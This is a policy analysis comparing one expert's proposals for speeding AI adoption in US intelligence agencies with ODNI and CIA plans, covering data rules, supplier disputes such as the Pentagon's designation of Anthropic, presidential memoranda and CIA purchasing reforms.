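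Data on US persons, chiefly citizens and permanent residents, poses the most difficulty. Strict rules limit what the CIA, the NSA and other agencies focused abroad may do with it, and large datasets rarely show whose data they contain. A file of phone locations around a foreign port, for example, may include American tourists but have no column for nationality. To remove the Americans, an analyst would first have to identify them by looking more closely at the people the rules protect. Harding says such information is often hard or impossible to identify and remove, and that the intelligence community has fallen far behind companies that face no such limits.

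Harding wants the intelligence community's open-source officials to work out with Congress what uses are appropriate and what protections the data needs. That is sensible, but it postpones the difficult decision about which limits to set. Congress could require agencies to delete Americans' data when they come across it, require a court order before they search for a named American, or forbid some data purchases altogether. The choice matters more with AI because a model can link scattered records to one person in minutes, so a dataset that seemed harmless when an analyst had to read it line by line may no longer be.

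### Two tiers of data for companies

Companies need realistic data to build and test tools for intelligence work, but agencies are reluctant to share it. In 2023, Harding and Ghoorhoo proposed a two-tier plan, which Harding repeated to the House committee. The first tier is a sanitised dataset, probably public, that researchers could use to train and develop AI. The second is a "sandbox", a closed testing environment where vetted companies could work and demonstrate their products.

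US companies would get into the sandbox by default. A security officer would have to show a security concern to keep one out, and the company could appeal to the agency's deputy director. At present, the company has to prove that it has no vulnerabilities. Nobody can prove that about complicated software, so an officer can refuse almost anyone.

It isn't clear how the default fits with the vetting. If vetting is thorough and comes first, the company still has to prove itself and the default changes little. If vetting is quick, the agency may let in a company it knows little about. Foreign intelligence services would notice that opportunity, and even a loyal American company can have an intruder on its network. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, reported in July that former officials had told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies were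 not keeping up with China's efforts to steal technology.

The agency could reduce that risk by making companies bring their models to the data and letting them take away test scores but no documents. It should also stop them from removing any model trained on the restricted data, since a model can sometimes reproduce passages it learned from. With those limits, access by default would be much easier to defend. Stone's version, an unclassified sandbox with no connection to working systems, is safer still but less realistic. Users and developers would test products there together over weeks or months.

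Sanitising a dataset for the public tier may remove the confusing or deceptive material that makes intelligence work hard, so a tool could do well on the dataset and later perform poorly in real use. A foreign government might also infer what the agency collects by looking at what it chooses to publish.

### Rotations and outside experts

In her statement to the committee, Harding suggests sending promising officers to a cloud provider, an AI company or another important business for a year. This is longer than the tours she proposed for security officers. The officers would learn how companies develop and price their products, and the companies would learn how an agency works.

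A company that hosts an officer on rotation might hire the officer, or the officer might return and favour the company's products. Harding's statement includes no safeguard against either. An agency could require officers to stay for a set period after the rotation and exclude them from decisions about their former hosts.

Harding also wants a reserve of outside scientists that security staff have already vetted. The IC can't employ every kind of specialist, but with this reserve, an agency facing an urgent question could give the right one a "one-day read-in", a briefing that clears the person to see the secrets involved. The reserve would be most valuable in fields where an agency needs help only occasionally. It would suit AI less well, because agencies need help with AI all the time and many of the best specialists work for companies that want their contracts.

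Agencies will therefore also need their own experts. Among federal AI projects whose origins agencies disclosed, Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72 percent of those in full use but only about half of those not yet deployed. This may mean that agencies are getting better at building their own tools, or that they can build prototypes but not expand them. Brookings concludes that they need permanent staff who can supervise suppliers in either case. The figures come from public inventories and are weak evidence about intelligence agencies.

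### When a supplier sets limits

The more an agency relies on commercial products, the harder it is to leave a supplier. Its data may sit in the supplier's format, its analysts know the supplier's tool, and a replacement needs a new security approval. Harding praises the idea of requiring systems to work together, which would make leaving easier, but her rule on in-house software would make it harder. In February 2026, *Pentagon AI Integration and Anthropic* (Fattahi 2026) described Claude as the only frontier model in use on classified military networks, and within weeks the Defense Department was trying to remove it.

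Anthropic's contracts barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, according to a later court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts, and on 26 February Anthropic refused them. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, as Tech Policy Press recounts, and in March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. The department gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that the ban also covers contractors.

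OpenAI, by contrast, accepted an "any lawful purposes" clause and negotiated safeguards that reportedly include restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and on directing fully autonomous weapons. Experts at the University of Oxford (2026) pointed out that the contract was unpublished and that Congress did not oversee the negotiations, so outsiders can't tell how far OpenAI's limits differ from Anthropic's.

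The courts have disagreed about the ban. In August a federal judge in California found a parallel designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government under a different law. In the majority's view, the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). In late November Morse thought the court would probably agree to rehear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed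 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

All this matters to the IC because the NSA and several other members belong to the Defense Department, and the president's order also covered the CIA. According to CFR, a foreign policy institute, the law at issue in Washington had been publicly used only once before, in 2025, against a Swiss cybersecurity company with Russian ties. That action applied only to IC contracts.

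Harding's proposals predate the dispute and address very little of it. The closest she comes is in the 2023 report, where she and Ghoorhoo warn in a passage on satellites that a company may disapprove of what a government does. They say Ukraine's dependence on one company for communications had left its security "at the whim of that company's leadership". They don't apply the warning to AI, although they recommend following industry on AI as well.

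Some of her ideas can be loosely applied to limits that suppliers place on use. An agency could treat a forbidden use as part of the missing 20 percent. A tool for summarising foreign news doesn't need to control weapons, so Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare wouldn't affect its users. By that reasoning, requiring "any lawful use" in every contract resembles the 30-feature list, since it can exclude a product over something the buyer will never do with it. The government answers that a missing feature stays the same after purchase, but a supplier that objects to a mission might change the product.

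Access by default wouldn't settle the dispute, because the department says it has a security concern and Harding doesn't say what counts as one. Her appeal mechanism wouldn't settle it either, because appeals end with a deputy and the secretary made the decision. Statements of objectives could make such disputes harder to foresee, because if the agency leaves the method to a contractor, the contractor may choose the model and accept its maker's terms. The Defense Department reportedly used Claude through a contract with Palantir in its attack on Venezuela.

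An agency would be better protected if it agreed on permitted uses with the supplier before buying, required notice of any change to the model, and kept a second supplier's product approved and ready. Even then, a contract term allowing "any lawful use" restricts an agency only as much as the law does. For commercial data about Americans, that limit depends on the rules Harding wanted the IC to work out with Congress in 2024.

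## How her reforms compare with ODNI and CIA plans and practice

Officials had endorsed several of Harding's ideas before she published them. ODNI issued an AI strategy, *The AIM Initiative*, in 2019, three years before the OSCAR report. The strategy called for "acceptable risk", quick adoption of the best commercial products, and internships and externships with industry. It also told agencies to respect need-to-know rules without using them as an excuse to limit data sharing.

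Where later policy matches Harding's proposals, that doesn't show she influenced it, because the agencies had already agreed with much of what she proposed on paper in the 2019 strategy. This helps explain her impatience, since she was still describing the same obstacles in 2022.

### Data plans since 2019

The 2019 strategy treated training data and the models built from it as property of the whole intelligence community. An agency that couldn't legally share its data could still share a model trained on it. Harding's texts concentrate on data, so the strategy's provision for sharing models was a useful addition.

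ODNI's *IC Data Strategy 2023–2025* asked all 18 intelligence organisations to adopt common services and make their data easier to find, combine and use with AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Debuts Updated Data Strategy for Intelligence Community; Lori Wade Quoted*, its four focus areas also included partnerships and a workforce that relies more on data. In June 2026, after the strategy's period had ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe was still promising to standardise data within his own agency, a much smaller task than standardising it across all 18.

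### Her verdict on the open-source strategy

ODNI and the CIA released their open-source intelligence strategy for 2024–2026 on 8 March 2024 (CIA, *IC OSINT Strategy Rollout*, 2024). The *IC OSINT Strategy* describes unclassified work as a chance to try "new partnership models" with companies and universities so that agencies can adopt tools faster. The public version was six pages long and gave few details about how the agencies would carry out the plan, according to The Record's *ODNI releases new open-source intelligence strategy with limited details*.

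In a commentary for CSIS, Harding called the open-source strategy an "essential, basic step" towards making open-source work a serious discipline. She approved of its priorities, particularly its plans for a common approach to buying and labelling data, but found it "thin on details".

Her doubts were about authority and money. The CIA's director manages open-source work for the whole intelligence community and delegates daily operations to the head of the Open Source Enterprise. The Defense Intelligence Agency leads military open-source work. ODNI's open-source executive coordinates them all, but Harding notes that he, like ODNI itself, has limited power to compel anyone.

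Congress has alternated between funding open-source work and underfunding it, so it may not keep paying for the data structuring Harding recommended. She also wanted a separate way to distribute open-source reports to officials without clearances.

Harding observes that the Open Source Enterprise has moved repeatedly within the CIA and ODNI. It may be moving again, since Ratcliffe announced in June 2026 that the CIA's digital directorate had given up its open-source duties but didn't say who would take them over. The strategy Harding reviewed runs only to the end of 2026.

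### From Biden's memorandum to Trump's

In October 2024 President Biden issued NSM-25, a national security memorandum on AI, published as the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) turned the memorandum into rules for the intelligence agencies. Avril Haines signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before the administration left office. The directive requires each agency to appoint a chief AI officer, list its models in a shared registry and manage risk under a common framework.

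Parts of the directive would please Harding. Agencies don't have to follow it when they test a commercial product to decide whether to buy it, provided they don't use the product in operations. That removes a layer of paperwork from low-side trials, though they still need security accreditation. Agency heads can also waive the minimum practices for managing AI risk if they report the waiver to the community's chief AI officer within three days. This is the nearest official equivalent to her idea of a senior person who accepts a risk openly, but it doesn't give anyone a way to appeal a security officer's refusal.

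Another part creates a barrier that Harding did not anticipate in her earlier work. If an AI system could plausibly reveal classified data it has handled, its output takes the highest classification of anything it has been exposed to, unless existing guidance allows a lower one. A summariser that has processed one top secret report might then have to mark its summary of a newspaper as top secret. Each agency's AI officer decides whether a system poses this risk. A cautious officer could make a good tool nearly useless for sharing information, though the rule is based on a real property of AI models and not only on a habit of secrecy.

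The directive also leaves ODNI officials to write the guidance on using AI to analyse Americans' data. Harding had wanted the agencies to settle the limits on such analysis with Congress.

President Trump rescinded NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). ICD 505's risk framework incorporates restrictions from the cancelled memorandum, but Trump ordered agency heads to bring their policies into line with the new one. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from putting governance first to putting speed first.

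Much of the new memorandum resembles Harding's list. Agencies are to use commercial or open-source AI, and to customise it or build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. They had until 3 October 2026 to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt the newest models from several suppliers. By the same date, officials were to start joint exchanges of data and models and start setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government, similar to the reserve of vetted scientists Harding proposed. However, these orders only require officials to begin the work, so holding a planning meeting could arguably satisfy some of them.

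The memorandum differs from her proposals in how it treats suppliers. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can switch off an AI system they depend on, or substantially change it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, unless they grant a temporary waiver. Harding's advice to follow industry included no such requirements. In CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, says the difficulty is that the government is among the largest customers of a technology it can't replicate or easily give up.

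### Faster buying at the CIA

The CIA has published the most specific claims about purchasing. In February 2026 it announced an acquisition framework that combines central vetting of suppliers with a simpler process for authorising software (CIA, 2026). The framework is meant to shorten the time between defining a need and getting permission to operate.

Ratcliffe gave figures for the old process in a speech that June, published as CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026). He said that before he took over, the average time to buy a new technology for the whole agency was "as long as 24 months". A security assessment then took at least nine more months, he added, and the whole process often lasted three years or longer. His account is better evidence for Harding's complaint than her own survey because he could see the agency's records, though a new director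 has some reason to make the old system look bad. Purchasing seems to be the first place to look for delays, since it could take more than twice as long as the security assessment.

The results since then are harder to judge. Ratcliffe said the CIA was moving towards completing most acquisitions within six months, and had made nearly 400 in the previous six months. He didn't say how many involved AI, how large they were or whether the products had passed their security assessments. The framework was less than five months old, so it can't account for all six months of purchases. FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI* called it "still nascent".

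Ratcliffe and Harding both want someone to take responsibility for risk, but he is delegating decisions to the lowest possible level, while she would let a disputed refusal go up to the deputy director. The two approaches are compatible if junior officials handle ordinary purchases and the deputy director settles disputes. But unless their superiors protect them from blame, junior officials with new authority still have the same reason to refuse. Ratcliffe's public promise to take "smart risks" helps a little, but it would help more if staff saw him defend someone whose project had failed.

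His host, Amazon Web Services, had also paid for the OSCAR report. At the same summit, the company offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits for moving work to its cloud by October 2030, according to FedScoop. The credits would reduce the cost of joining the cloud without making it easier to leave. Weeks earlier, Trump had criticised "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" in his memorandum.

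### Proposals, promises and results

ODNI has worked more on security approvals. In March 2026, ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort* reported that the shared repository of authorisations was running and that new policies encouraged agencies to accept each other's approvals. The release gives no approval times from before or after the change. ODNI was still developing its policy framework for AI adoption.

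The table compares Harding's main proposals with the official record.

| Reform | Harding's proposal | Official commitment | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior acceptance of risk | Appeals that end with the deputy director | ODNI lets agency heads waive minimum AI risk practices | Ratcliffe had promised "smart risks" and delegated purchasing decisions |
| Low-side testing | Try tools on open-source data before moving them to classified systems | The 2024 open-source strategy backs this, and ICD 505 exempts tests before purchase | The CIA had run its open-source AI tool since 2023 |
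| Shared data | A common structure and catalogue, with limits agreed with Congress | The White House ordered joint data and model exchanges | The CIA had announced a "data sprint" to standardise its own holdings |
| Buying by outcome | Statements of objectives | Trump's memorandum and the CIA's February announcement promise speed but don't mention statements of objectives | The CIA had counted nearly 400 purchases of all kinds in six months |
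| Commercial products first | Agencies must prove that their own software would be better | The White House prefers commercial or open-source AI unless security or the mission rules out a commercial product | The CIA was seeking several suppliers after the dispute with Anthropic |
| Exchanges with industry | Year-long rotations and a reserve of vetted scientists | *The AIM Initiative* promised externships, and the White House ordered a reserve of AI experts | The CIA had opened an Office of Corporate Partnerships, which is a contact point for companies |

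Harding's reforms agree most closely with ODNI and CIA plans and practice on commercial products, which suppliers and agency leaders both had their own reasons to want. Buying by outcome has the least visible support. That matters because faster buying won't fix a bad specification, and an agency could still sign a contract in six months for 30 features it doesn't need.

ODNI's weak authority affects most of these reforms. Defense One noted in March 2026 that Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, wanted to bring In-Q-Tel, a venture capital firm backed by the CIA, under ODNI's management. The CIA resisted. By October, Jay Clayton held Gabbard's job and had also taken charge of AI policy at the White House (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The White House post may help Clayton press the agencies to cooperate, but it also covers domestic technology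 and economic policy, so Clayton will have to divide attention between those and the agencies' software.

### How much AI do the agencies use?

Announcements are much easier to find than evidence of routine use. The best example of a system that officers can use is OSIRIS, the CIA's open-source intelligence tool, which SC Media describes as using technology similar to ChatGPT's. Its launch shows that an agency could use generative AI on public data fairly early, but it doesn't show how many analysts rely on the tool.

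In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, David DiMolfetta reported in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Over the next few years, the agency planned to build AI "coworkers" into its analysis software to help draft key judgements, edit text and check drafts against its standards. Ellis said that within a decade officers would manage teams of AI agents.

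That goes well beyond OSCAR, which would have left the judgement to the analyst.

It is less certain how independently the AI produced the report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written with no human involvement, but Defense One's article does not. A person may still have chosen the question, selected the sources or approved the text. ICD 505 also keeps staff accountable for any analysis they base on AI, so someone at the agency should have been accountable for this report. Defense One's article doesn't give the report's subject or readers, or any measure of its accuracy. A single report shows only that the agency can produce one, and the 300 projects could range from week-long experiments to systems that thousands of people use every day.

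Two CIA officials were more modest in January, at an industry event covered by ClearanceJobs. Asked about the next 18 to 24 months, Larry Taxson, who oversees the delivery of digital tools, said he hoped analysts would arrive in the morning to find that software had already sorted the relevant intelligence for them. Apart from including classified material, this is close to what Harding proposed in 2022, and a senior official was still describing it as a goal four years later.

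The NSA would also create a mission centre for AI, starting in October 2026 and reaching full operation in January 2027, according to a report cited in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026). The centre may give AI projects a more powerful sponsor, but creating it is a management change and provides little evidence of how analysts do their daily work.

Better measures would be the share of analysts who use a tool every week, the number of finished reports it contributed to and the errors that reviewers caught. An agency might have to keep some of these figures secret, but it should still collect them, because the number of projects can rise every year while most analysts keep working as before.

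### What officials blame

In ClearanceJobs' paraphrase of his remarks at the January event, Israel Soong, the CIA's deputy chief AI officer, named culture and talent as the greatest barriers to AI adoption, ahead of technology. This supports Harding, but the two mean different things by culture. Harding was thinking of weak demand and obstructive policies, while Soong was concerned with problems that arise after an agency has acquired a tool, such as dividing work between people and machines and giving officers good reasons to trust the output.

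Harding gives talent less attention in her diagnosis. Soong wanted experts on particular missions who understood AI well enough to apply it properly, and the CIA had created training and a "learning badge" for them. Taxson repeatedly raised what he called plumbing, such as moving data reliably from distant sites and preparing it for AI systems to search. He also worried about paying for a thousand custom tools that all did nearly the same job. These technical and financial barriers make Harding's claim that the technology is mostly ready look too simple, because the systems around a model may not be ready even if the model is.

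The record largely confirms what Harding wrote in 2022 about purchasing and security reviews. The delays in Ratcliffe's figures are as bad as she claimed, and they apparently lasted until at least the start of 2025. But her account is becoming outdated, since agencies now have orders to move faster and some have changed their procedures. The next problems seem to be cost, trust, the classification of AI output and disputes with suppliers.

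None of this refutes Harding, but the CIA's reforms will fairly test her argument. If the agency cuts the time for most purchases to six months and analysts take up the tools soon afterwards, slow purchasing was a large part of the problem. If contracts speed up but use stays low, the more likely explanations are poor tools, poor data or analysts who don't want the tools.

### The case for caution

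The slow pace may also have prevented some mistakes. *The AIM Initiative* warned in 2019 that an image classifier trained on ground-level photographs might fail on overhead images, and that a model could become less accurate as the world changed. It also said that fooling an AI system takes much less effort than building one. Models have improved greatly since then, but the last warning still applies, especially to tools that read public data.

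Weak oversight is a separate worry. EPIC, a privacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump's memorandum gives only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The University of Virginia's *U.S. Intelligence Community Data Policy and AI Risk Matrix* (2026) identifies unresolved governance problems at every stage of handling intelligence data, which faster adoption could make worse.

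EPIC's criticism is partly fair. The memorandum requires testing, bans unlawful surveillance and holds agency heads responsible. But it cancelled the earlier restrictions before officials had written their replacements, and it puts some of the new policy in a classified annex that the public can't examine. Agencies could also have been buying models quickly before they had agreed on how to test them, because officials had the same 120 days to speed up purchasing and to submit standard testing methods, which then needed further review before publication.

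These arguments justify spending time on tests, and perhaps the nine months that the CIA's security assessments used to take. They do little to justify the 24 months before that, because negotiating a contract doesn't show whether a model makes things up or whether an adversary can fool it.
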